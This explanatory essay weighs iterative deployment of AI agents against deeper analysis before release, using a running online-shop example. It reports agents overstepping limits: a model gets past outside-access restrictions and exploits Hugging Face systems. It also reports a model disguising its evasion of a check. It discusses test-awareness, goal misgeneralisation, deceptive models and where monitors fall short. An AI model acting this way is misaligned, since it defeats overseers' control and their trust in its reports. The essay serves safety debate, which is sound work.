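# Iterative Deployment or Deeper Analysis First: How to Learn Whether AI Agents Are Safe

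## What agents are, how they are released and how they are examined

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or calling other services. Programmers were the first to use agents heavily, and businesses are now trying them in customer service, sales and finance. An agent may work for hours without supervision. The companies that build agents disagree about how to learn whether they are safe. One camp favours iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and using what developers learn from each step to make the next one safer. The other camp wants developers to judge whether an agent is safe before real use begins, because agents can take actions that cannot be undone. Staged release is a middle position that widens an agent's access step by step and requires evidence before each step.

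There is no generally agreed definition of an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines agents by their tools, as above. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, add that an agent pursues goals with little or no human oversight. This would exclude a system that asks permission before every action, even though its owner could let it act unsupervised by changing a setting. The definition by tools covers the system in either setting. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, treats being an agent as a matter of degree, based on how difficult a system's goals are, how complex its surroundings are, how well it copes with surprises and how far it can go without help. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the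 competing criteria, points out that most of today's agents are not fully autonomous.

### One task, from instruction to outside effect

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) distinguishes agents, which act, from chatbots, which answer. Technically, the difference is a loop in which ordinary software around the language model turns the model's output into actions, carries them out with tools and feeds the results back to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

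Suppose an online shop's checkout page charges some customers sales tax twice. An engineer tells the agent to fix the bug and publish the fix. The software first assembles a text containing standing instructions, a list of the available tools, rules on which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission, and finally the engineer's request. It sends this text to the model, which returns either a closing message or a request to use a tool. The model first requests a search of the shop's files. The software runs the search, adds the result to the text and sends everything back. Over the next rounds, the agent opens a file, rewrites a line and runs the shop's automatic checks. One check fails, so it rewrites the line again. When the checks pass, it uses a publishing tool to copy the new code to the shop's live servers. The model then returns a closing message, such as "I fixed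 the double tax charge and published the change", and the loop stops.

By the time the engineer sees that message, the shop may already have charged customers under the new code. As Bolin notes, an agent's output includes more than its message to the user, and the main output is often the code it has changed. The message could look the same even if the repair had removed the tax altogether. A chatbot given the same complaint could only have suggested a repair, which a person would have had to copy, try and publish. In Anthropic's study, publishing bug fixes to live web applications ranked among the riskier kinds of agent work, though at only 3.6 on a ten-point scale.

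An agent's trajectory is the whole sequence of steps it takes on a task. A single instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls. When the accumulated text grows too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a condensed version, which later steps then rely on. Looking at steps one at a time can mislead. Opening a settings file and logging in to a server are both routine, but together they are a breach if the agent found the server's password in that file and the engineer had meant to keep the agent off the server. The model's developer may be unable to see that the steps are connected. Anthropic, for example, had no reliable way to link its business customers' separate requests into whole sessions.

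Often nobody reads an agent's steps as they happen. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval of each action by default, but its most experienced users let it run without approval in more than 40% of sessions. They still supervise it, and interrupt it more often than beginners do, but they watch the work as a whole and can step in only if they notice that something looks wrong.

### The usual order of exposure

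A new agent normally goes through four stages: testing in a sandbox, use inside the company that built it, access for a limited group outside, and general release. In testing, a sandbox is a closed computing environment that should keep the agent's actions from reaching the outside world. A sandbox for the shop might contain a copy of the website, invented customers and a payment service that moves no money. Engineers also use the word for restrictions on an agent doing real work, and these restrictions may give only partial protection. The ones that Bolin describes, for example, cover only the command-line tool that comes with Codex. Tools that the user connects from elsewhere, which could include the shop's publishing tool, must enforce their own limits.

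Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, went through three of the four stages. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company held a 24-hour internal review, its first of this kind, before letting staff use an early version widely. It wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's systems. Internal use began on February 24. On April 7 Anthropic published its assessment and announced that it would give access only to a set of partners who maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity. It withheld general release. In the six weeks between those dates, staff used the model for real work as well as testing it, and Anthropic reports that internal use exposed problems in its safety processes.

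In June 2026, OpenAI similarly released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners first. The US government had requested the restriction and approved the partners. OpenAI objected to making this arrangement permanent, but it also gave its own reason for a phased release. It said the model was a large step up in capability and might create unforeseen risks when combined with other tools, the Los Angeles Times reported in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

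These stages can change, and examination can start earlier. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess its models during training, though it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Access can also be withdrawn, as when Anthropic shut off two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users after a government order of June 12, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

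Those two products are one model in two forms, so calling a model "released" doesn't specify who can use it or with which safeguards. Anthropic says Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and is available only to a few trusted partners. Partnership on AI's *Deployment Guidance* likewise distinguishes closed development, restricted access through a company's own service, and release of the model itself.

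An agent's release can expand when the agent is allowed to do more, as well as when it gets more users or new kinds of users. The shop could begin by letting its agent read code and suggest repairs. Later it could let the agent change the code, then publish changes, then work through the night on a list of complaints. The model might stay the same throughout, and none of these steps would be announced, yet each would increase the harm the agent could do. Anthropic similarly treats autonomy as a feature of a particular deployment, shaped by the model, the user and the product.

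Deployment therefore means any use of an agent for real work with real effects, including use inside the company that built it. Bengio and colleagues also count internal use as deployment. In the shop example, if the shop had built the agent itself and given no outsider access to it, the faulty tax code would still have reached customers. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, adds in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that thieves may steal a powerful model and insiders may misuse it before the public hears of it. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that leading companies use their best models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, predicts that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that develop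 them. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, notes that California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models.

People now disagree about whether internal use should come second, after sandbox tests and before general release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed laws that would require risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators working inside the companies, along with speed limits on the use of AI to improve AI. The podcaster Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, replied that a company should not use a model to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. Patel argued that the data centre where agents build the next model is the most dangerous place to deploy them, so a model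 too risky for the public is too risky for that job. Patel's proposal would keep sandbox tests first but put general release before the most consequential internal use.

### Tests, audits and safety cases

Pre-deployment analysis covers everything developers do to judge an agent before real use. The most common part is behavioural testing, in which testers give the agent tasks, usually in a sandbox, and record what it does. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic built one test of destructive behaviour from transcripts of earlier Claude Code sessions. Test results are less reliable if the model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

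In an interpretability audit, researchers examine a model's internal computations as well as its outputs to look for hidden goals or behaviours. As part of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview, for example, researchers studied the internal patterns that accompany destructive actions and looked for signs that the model had recognised a test without mentioning it in its output.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It can draw on tests, audits and the safeguards around the agent. It applies only to that use and setting, so a safety case for an agent that suggests repairs to an engineer does not cover the same agent once it can publish them.

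### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

All of this work examines both an agent's capabilities and its propensities. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, describes capabilities as the tasks an agent can complete and propensities as the behaviours it may show while completing them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a more precise account of capability from philosophers, in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at something when it "tried". This account leaves open whether and when the system would try.

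*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) shows how measuring a model's capabilities differs from measuring its leanings. A question that measures capability has a right answer, whereas a question about leanings can have no wrong one. For example, one of the paper's questions about risk aversion offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The researchers measured four leanings, including a tendency to give opinions beyond one's knowledge. They found that models of similar ability performed differently, in predictable ways, when their leanings differed.

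The shop's agent can repair and publish code, so it can also break code and switch off an automatic check that blocks its work. The shop cannot remove those capabilities without losing the help it wanted. It needs to know how often, and in what circumstances, the agent would switch off the check when the repair proves difficult. Bengio and colleagues define alignment itself as a propensity, the tendency of a system to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms.

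The dispute over testing and release is mostly about propensity, because a single success proves a capability, while a propensity is a rate that depends on the situations the agent encounters. Suppose an agent wrongly disables a check in one run out of 10,000. A thousand test runs would have about a 90% chance of missing the fault, even if the tests matched real work perfectly, while a million real runs would produce about 100 cases. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests cannot generally rule out a given harmful behaviour.

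How much harm a model could do still depends on how capable it is. The government intervened over GPT-5.6 largely because of what such models could help attackers do. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date by nearly every measure it had, but warned that the model's rare misaligned actions could be very concerning because it was so capable.

### The question

Given the existing evidence about an agent, what should be required before it gets more access? More access may mean more users, wider permissions, longer runs without supervision or a move from internal to outside use. For example, the shop might be deciding whether to let its agent publish on its own at night, after the agent has completed 500 repairs in a sandbox and engineers have spent six weeks checking and publishing its suggestions. A supporter of iterative deployment might ask for little beyond good monitoring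 and a quick way to switch the agent off. Someone who puts analysis first would want an audit and a safety case for unsupervised publishing. Under staged release, the shop would have decided in advance what evidence this permission requires and how to withdraw the permission.

The answer depends partly on how strong the evidence can be before release, and partly on whether the agent's actions are reversible, meaning that someone can fully undo their effects within the time that matters and without unacceptable expense or harm. It also depends on the detection lag, the time between the start of a failure and the moment when someone able to stop it understands it. A long detection lag can make an action irreversible, as in a case Shavit and colleagues imagined: a user outside Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and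 the user notices too late to get a refund. Finally, the answer depends on how much harm early failures do, who bears it, and how much people learn from them.

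## The case for learning from real deployment

OpenAI has made the fullest case for iterative deployment, and some academic researchers hold versions of it. The argument has five premises: tests cannot anticipate everything an agent will do, no laboratory can fully reproduce the people and systems the agent will encounter, failures do less harm today than they will when agents are more capable, lessons from one model carry over to the next, and society adapts to AI by using it.

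### The five premises

A set of tests covers the situations its designers thought of. The online shop might test whether its agent calculates tax correctly and reports failed checks. Its engineers might never think to test what the agent does when a note in an old file contradicts their request. Long tasks make such gaps harder to avoid. If an agent chose among ten actions at every step, a five-step task would have 100,000 possible trajectories, and a 50-step task would have 10^50. After one of its models surprised it, OpenAI concluded in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

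Even a test of the right situation may not match the conditions of real use. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that passed internal validation and then failed in use. They argue that governing AI by analysing risks in advance works poorly because the risks are so hard to determine before deployment. Developers can narrow the gap between tests and deployment with deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model responds to the openings of real conversations, but those conversations have to come from earlier deployments.

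Failures may do less damage if they happen early. An agent that repairs a checkout page can lose the shop some money, while a later agent that runs the whole business could ruin it. If developers can discover some kinds of failure only through experience, they should find them while agents are weak. But the early failures must also be tolerable, and that depends on an agent's permissions as well as its ability, because even a mediocre agent could empty the shop's bank account if it had access.

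Low-stakes failures are worth accepting only if their lessons apply to later models. If the next model fails in entirely different ways, its developers will have accepted the harm from the early failures and learned little about the ones that matter. OpenAI's answer to this problem depends on a claim about how AI progresses, discussed below.

OpenAI observed in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that daily life went on much as before when computers passed the popular version of the Turing test, which requires a machine to converse like a person. That suggests people can absorb a large advance without much disruption, but it doesn't show that they prepared for the next one. RAND (2026), a policy research organisation, wants governments to aim for resilience, the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, and says the existing wait-and-see approach to AI has failed to build it. If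 RAND is right, deployment alone will not make society adapt, and people will also have to act on what they learn from it.

### Continuous and discontinuous progress

OpenAI set out its approach to safety in March 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive at a single moment, when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. If AGI arrived that way, existing systems would reveal little about it. Developers could only practise for that moment, by treating weak systems with more caution than their abilities seem to call for.

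OpenAI now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". According to the company, people who expected a sudden leap to AGI thought releasing ChatGPT harmed safety, while those who expected gradual progress saw the release as a chance to learn.

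The doctrine has limits that its critics sometimes leave out. OpenAI wrote that it assesses models before and after deployment, and that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also expected that some future models might be too risky for ordinary release, in which case it might restrict them to trusted users or closed settings, or release only the tools and technologies the models had developed.

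### The GPT-2 precedent

OpenAI's example of the older way of thinking was GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading news, impersonations and spam, so it first released only a version less than a tenth the size of the full model. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. In 2025 it described its initial refusal to release GPT-2 in full as outsized caution.

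Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 announcement and later headed OpenAI's policy research, disputed this history, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. Brundage said the release had followed the principle of iterative deployment exactly, because OpenAI released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He also said that nothing about the release assumed a sudden leap to AGI. The 2019 announcement supports him. In it, OpenAI gave the misuse of generated text as its reason, called the decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right.

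*GPT-2 1.5B release* summarises OpenAI's nine months of staged release. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the full model's writing 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the version half its size. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* had estimated that a usable detector would need at least 99.9% accuracy. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

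Most of this knowledge came from planned research between releases, including some on a version not yet public. Only the finding about misuse came from watching how people used the released models. GPT-2 is therefore at least as good a precedent for staged release as for learning from use.

MIT Technology Review reported in 2019 that some researchers saw OpenAI's caution with GPT-2 as a smart precaution and others as a publicity stunt. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, argues that the worries look silly only in hindsight. Critics wanted OpenAI to release the whole model at once, when nobody knew what people would do with it, and a developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. Releasing it in steps let OpenAI learn how people used it while it could still stop the release. The case is a weak guide to agents, though, because GPT-2 only produced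 text, which did nothing until a person used it.

### A long-running model inside OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI published a much more relevant example. It had built a model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, OpenAI saw unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside it.

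In one case, staff had told the model to share its results only inside the company, but the public project it was working on asked contributors to submit results openly. The model followed the project's instructions and spent an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen and used it. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When an automatic check blocked it, it disguised what it was doing, while stating in its comments to the user that it was avoiding the check.

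OpenAI paused access and turned the failures it had seen into adversarial tests meant to resemble real work in content and length. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained this model to retain them. It gave users better ways to inspect what the agent had done in a session. According to OpenAI, improving the model's results on the incident-based tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This matters for the doctrine because it suggests that tests built from old failures can help prevent new ones.

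The company also began to monitor whole trajectories. Most earlier controls checked single actions, blocking forbidden ones and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. These controls can miss a harmful sequence of permitted steps, as when the shop agent logged in with a password it had found. The new monitor follows the session as it develops and looks for signs that the agent is evading an instruction or a safety limit. It can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether the agent continues.

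OpenAI checked the monitor by replaying a small set of the internal situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. The misses included an agent that used broader permissions than it needed and one that explored other machines without good reason. In another, the agent issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, and the failure was minor partly because the command happened to time out.

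OpenAI then restored limited access. When it published its report several weeks later, it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards since.

### What the episode supports

The episode is strong evidence that a developer's tests can miss serious problems, but weaker evidence that only real use could have revealed them. The unwanted public submission happened during an internal evaluation on a public benchmark, and the attempt to obtain private solutions involved a system for scoring answers. A longer sandbox test, with someone reading the whole record, might have exposed the same persistence. OpenAI noted that evaluations designed for models that work for shorter periods may miss such behaviour.

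The conditions were also unusually favourable. The few users worked for OpenAI, which had built the model, was monitoring the work and could cut off access. If OpenAI had released the same model to the public, many more people would have used it in settings that the company could not inspect. The episode therefore supports limited deployment under close watch, which advocates of staged release also want, but offers little support for using a general release to find out whether an agent is safe.

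The replay provides limited reassurance because the cases were few and came from failures that OpenAI already knew about. Even if the monitor had caught all 20 serious failures in 20 independent cases, it could still miss up to about 14% of such failures, at the usual 95% confidence level. That figure also assumes that future failures resemble past ones. OpenAI cautioned that the model might not repeat its misbehaviour in a replay, partly because its behaviour varies at random.

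Developers can fix only the failures they notice. The model that evaded the automatic check openly described its purpose, which made the evasion easier to recognise. Without that description, the evasion might never have become a test or influenced the monitor's design. The good record after access resumed has the same limitation, because it leaves out any kind of failure the monitor misses.

A month later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described changes OpenAI had made after its agents exploited systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and the training runs it considered riskiest, and had not covered every training or testing run in which models used tools. It extended monitoring to all tool-using evaluations and reinforcement-learning runs (training by reward) for its more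 capable models. Detectors now examine a model's internal activity and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which review the full sequence of actions. OpenAI estimated that this adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors.

### Whether progress is smooth enough

AI's failures need not change steadily just because its abilities grow steadily, though OpenAI's case for continuity combines both claims. An agent with a 1% chance of getting past a restriction on each attempt will almost always fail if it gives up after one. A later model that is no more skilful but makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of getting through. The long-running model's failures had a similar cause, since it often kept trying where earlier models gave up.

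thezvi makes a broader version of this objection. Progress can look gradual on most measures and still include changes after which old precautions stop working, and GPT-4 and OpenAI's first reasoning model may have been such changes. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each changes little. He doubted that OpenAI's systems would always differ so little from the ones before.

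A defender can reply that this is a reason to release models more often. If a company keeps several generations to itself, everyone else faces a larger step when it finally releases one. Frequent releases can make the steps the public sees smaller, but a small step in ability may still bring a large change in danger. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that if AI continues on its current path, the next few years will probably bring jumps in capability at least as large as those of the past three years.

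thezvi accepts iterative deployment for current models with proper precautions, on the condition that developers also use it to work out when to stop. OpenAI did slow down in August 2026, though because of internal tests and not experience with users. It could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had "critical" cyber capabilities, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). At that level, as OpenAI defines it, a model could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The company expanded its testing and security before any release and paused internal work that did not meet the stricter rules. As with GPT-2, it held a model back because of what the model might make possible. For a model that might have such abilities, the premise that early failures are cheap no longer holds.

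### Whether lessons carry over

Some lessons from deployment should stay useful longer than others. Closing one hole in a sandbox helps little against a model that can find another. The discovery that models forget instructions during long runs is more general, and monitoring whole trajectories could help with many later models. OpenAI also has some evidence that alignment has improved from one model to the next. Pachocki described GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but he credited research advances that had been in progress for a long time, so experience with deployed models may explain only part of the gain.

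Pachocki also gave reasons to doubt that good behaviour will carry over reliably. Researchers have no satisfactory theory of how models apply what they learned in training to new situations, and more capable models will meet situations further from their training. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents refrained from manipulating people but took other actions outside their task and against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them.

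Developers may also understand less of what happens in each deployment, even if they have more deployments to learn from. OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Pachocki says this is becoming less dependable because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

A model might also behave well until it has enough power to do otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can address during development and use. They point out that developers can examine a model's internals and that better AI helps detect deception. If they are wrong, a clean record in minor work could mislead the people deciding whether to give an agent more important work.

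### Resilience and learning outside OpenAI

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a position close to OpenAI's, but they focus more on how organisations adopt technology than on what a developer learns about its model. Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a system must perform well in less critical work long before anyone trusts it with important decisions. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, and it would never advance to more important work.

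Organisations do not always move so carefully. The same essay describes a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law as inadequately tested. It also compares self-driving cars with social media. When a self-driving car crashes, people can usually connect the harm to the company responsible. Cruise lost its licence, and Waymo, which was more cautious, moved ahead. The harms attributed to social media feeds are much harder to trace, and people still dispute them after decades of use. Learning from deployment should therefore work better when people can see an agent's failures and trace them to a cause, as with a wrong tax charge that follows a particular change to the shop's code.

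Kapoor and Narayanan also oppose most government restrictions on releasing models. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that such limits gain only a few months, because models that anyone can download follow closely behind the best closed ones. They would rather strengthen hospitals, schools, power grids and other likely targets. They accept that precaution is sometimes justified, that evaluations before release can give defenders time to prepare, and that the transition will not be smooth by default. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan say that alignment is only one part of a broad set of defences and that resilience is the most neglected part.

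The argument for resilience is stronger for misuse than for an agent's own mistakes. Whether a persuasive email is marketing or fraud depends on facts the model may not have, so testing the model alone can't settle the question. Much of the protection has to come from email filters and trained staff. But a shop that plans to let an agent control its payments can examine the agent and limit its permissions first, and resilience is no reason to skip either step.

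### Whose interest the argument serves

OpenAI earns money by releasing models, and some critics think this explains its philosophy. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science, told Nolan that the 2025 statement felt like marketing and gave the company an excuse to release systems without proper sandbox testing. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, called the approach "reckless experimenting on the public".

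Brundage criticised the burden of proof in OpenAI's account of GPT-2, which he read as implying that a company should keep releasing models unless it has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. If only deployment provides good evidence, this rule would favour release almost every time, because the evidence against a release would arrive after it.

An argument can be correct even if the company making it profits from it, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't sell AI models, make much of the same case. OpenAI has also slowed its own development at times. It wrote that in August 2026 it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. In November it said that a further pause in September had come at a "real competitive cost", and proposed that developers demonstrate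 adequate safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). These decisions count against the charge that OpenAI always puts release first, but they also bring its practice closer to what supporters of analysis before deployment want.

A release affects competitors as well as users. thezvi argues that ChatGPT's main effects were to set off a surge of interest in AI and spending on it, and to bring OpenAI money and attention. Any safety lessons have to be weighed against that acceleration, and OpenAI is poorly placed to judge because it gained from it. The July episode raises the same problem on a smaller scale, since OpenAI chose who used the model, decided which remaining failures were minor and selected the examples that outsiders could read.

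## The case for deeper analysis before deployment

People who want deeper analysis before deployment agree with OpenAI that sandbox tests miss serious problems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out that users found ways around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. OpenAI treats such failures as a reason to learn from use, while Dalrymple and colleagues demand stronger evidence before use because of them.

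The weakness of sandbox tests therefore can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether developers can survive and repair the failures that tests miss. If they can, they can release an agent and learn from it, but if some failures are beyond repair, they need a better way to find those before release. The case for deeper analysis also assumes that it can find what the tests missed. Someone who doubts this, and still fears failures beyond repair, has a reason not to build the agent at all.

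### From action to irreversible failure

One reason to analyse agents more deeply before deployment is that they can act before anyone checks their work, as the shop's agent does when it publishes a repair. Some of the effects are permanent. The shop can refund a wrong charge, but it can't undo the harm if the agent emails the customer list to a stranger. Incidents so far have done little damage, but Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said that similar behaviour by very powerful systems might cause "irreversible harms", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*.

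An agent may also behave well while it expects scrutiny and differently later, even without any deceit. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns a goal that produces good behaviour in training and testing but bad behaviour in deployment. Suppose the engineers wanted the shop's agent to charge the right tax, but it learned to make the automatic checks pass. Both goals lead to the same code in a sandbox with good checks, but to different code on the live site, where a new tax rule has no check yet. An agent that recognises a test could also adjust its behaviour deliberately. More tests of the same kind would then make the engineers more confident without making the agent safer.

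The last premise is that people can't use what they learn from a failure if the failure removes their power to correct it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for about two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, gives a small example in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). NASA's Viking 1 probe had worked on Mars for six years when, in November 1982, engineers sent it new software to manage its battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The probe could no longer receive updates, including any that might have fixed the mistake. An agent could do something similar by deleting the shop's backups and locking the engineers out of the servers.

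NASA could still apply the lesson to later probes, and other shops could learn from what ruined this one. The lesson is lost only if the failure disables everyone who could have used it. The full argument therefore applies mainly to agents far more powerful than the shop's. For ordinary agents, it supports a narrower requirement: before developers give an agent permissions that would let it disable backups, monitoring or the off switch, they should have evidence that it won't.

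### Audits and safety cases before each release

Supporters of this view disagree about how much evidence is enough. Moderate supporters ask for independent audits and a safety case before each release. An October 2026 opinion article in the Observer takes roughly this position. The writer would let companies keep researching and building at full speed, and would slow only the broad release of new models. Because companies profit from being first, the writer doesn't want a developer to be "the only party deciding whether its own model is safe enough". Government regulators could evaluate the models, or independent groups could apply standards that the industry had agreed on.

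The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, thinks checking a model at release is too late. Its *Why we should regulate AI before development* describes testing before deployment as "necessary but not sufficient", partly because a dangerous model already exists by the time anyone tests it. Someone could steal it, or staff could release it by accident. People can also change a model after it passes. The think tank cites research in which a few adversarial training examples broke a model's safety restrictions, possibly for as little as $200. It wants governments to decide in advance which systems are too risky to develop.

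A supporter of the moderate form can answer the point about later changes by treating every new tool, permission or round of training as a new release. Developers would then need a quick way to update a safety case, because an agent like the shop's might change every week. The point about theft is harder to answer, because a check at release can't prevent someone from stealing the model from the laboratory before then.

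### Quantitative guarantees

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to bear the burden of showing that a system is safe once it passes some threshold of risk or capability, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants do. They consider experimental tests insufficient on their own and propose a quantitative guarantee built from three components. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A world model describes how the agent's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier uses the world model to check the agent against the specification, and produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of a violation, that other people can inspect.

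For the shop, the specification might allow at most one wrong tax charge per million orders. The world model would cover the checkout code, the payment service, the tax rules and the orders customers might place. The verifier would have to show that no change the agent could publish would push the error rate above that limit.

Tests can also produce such a number, but only under strong assumptions. If an agent completes *n* independent runs without a failure, the shop can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million clean runs. If each run lasted an hour, 3,000 copies of the agent could finish them in about six weeks. Making the runs resemble real work is much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose excellent record might stop being a good guide once other drivers got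 used to the car and drove more aggressively around it.

Safeguards can also be weaker than they appear. If two monitors each miss one dangerous action in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will miss the same action only one time in a million. If both run on the same AI model, they may tend to miss the same actions, and the rate at which both fail could be close to one in 1,000.

The guarantee depends on the world model. If the shop's world model leaves out an old note that contradicts the engineer's request, the agent can still misbehave even if the proof is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the world model to include every relevant future effect and, where possible, to overestimate what could go wrong. That looks achievable for a narrow task such as calculating tax, but very far off for an agent that can act on the whole internet. Yudkowsky goes further and denies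 that mathematics could prove an AI safe even in principle, because real conditions will differ from those in training and testing.

Dalrymple and colleagues also cite the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This history supports the case for theory, but engineers built and lost many bridges before they had the theory, which is closer to the process that OpenAI defends.

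### Not building highly autonomous agents

The strongest form of the view rejects some agents altogether, at least for now. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank systems at five levels by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no influence on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses tools, and above that it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the top level, it writes and runs new code "beyond predefined constraints". Mitchell and colleagues want developers to stay below the top level and build semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control.

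They reached this position by collecting statements about agents from research, product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports, and sorting the benefits and harms under values such as safety, privacy and accuracy. They concluded that the risks to people grow as users hand over control. They reasoned about what could go wrong but did not measure how often agents at each level fail.

Their definition is also hard to apply to current coding agents. The shop's agent writes and runs its own code, which seems to put it at the top level, but it works within permissions that the shop has set. If those permissions count as predefined constraints, the proposal rules out few existing products, and what matters in practice is how reliably the permissions restrict the agent. If they don't count, the proposal rules out tools that programmers use every day.

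Bengio and colleagues are more concerned with general-purpose agents that match or exceed people at almost every task. They argue that nobody has shown that an irreversible loss of control is impossible, and that its likelihood is very hard to estimate. They invoke the precautionary principle for extreme harms of unknown probability, and take it to mean "avoiding experimenting or innovating in potentially catastrophic ways". Instead, they propose Scientist AI, a system that would explain data and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. It could help human researchers. If society builds powerful agents anyway, they recommend using it to check an agent's proposed actions and block any whose estimated risk is too high.

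Yoshua Bengio is an author of both this proposal and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The two are compatible because a strong enough guarantee could justify building a dangerous system, and until developers can provide one, they should build something else. The proposal's weakness is that Scientist AI is a research plan, so developers who followed the advice today would have to give up highly capable agents before they had the substitute.

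### The first critical try

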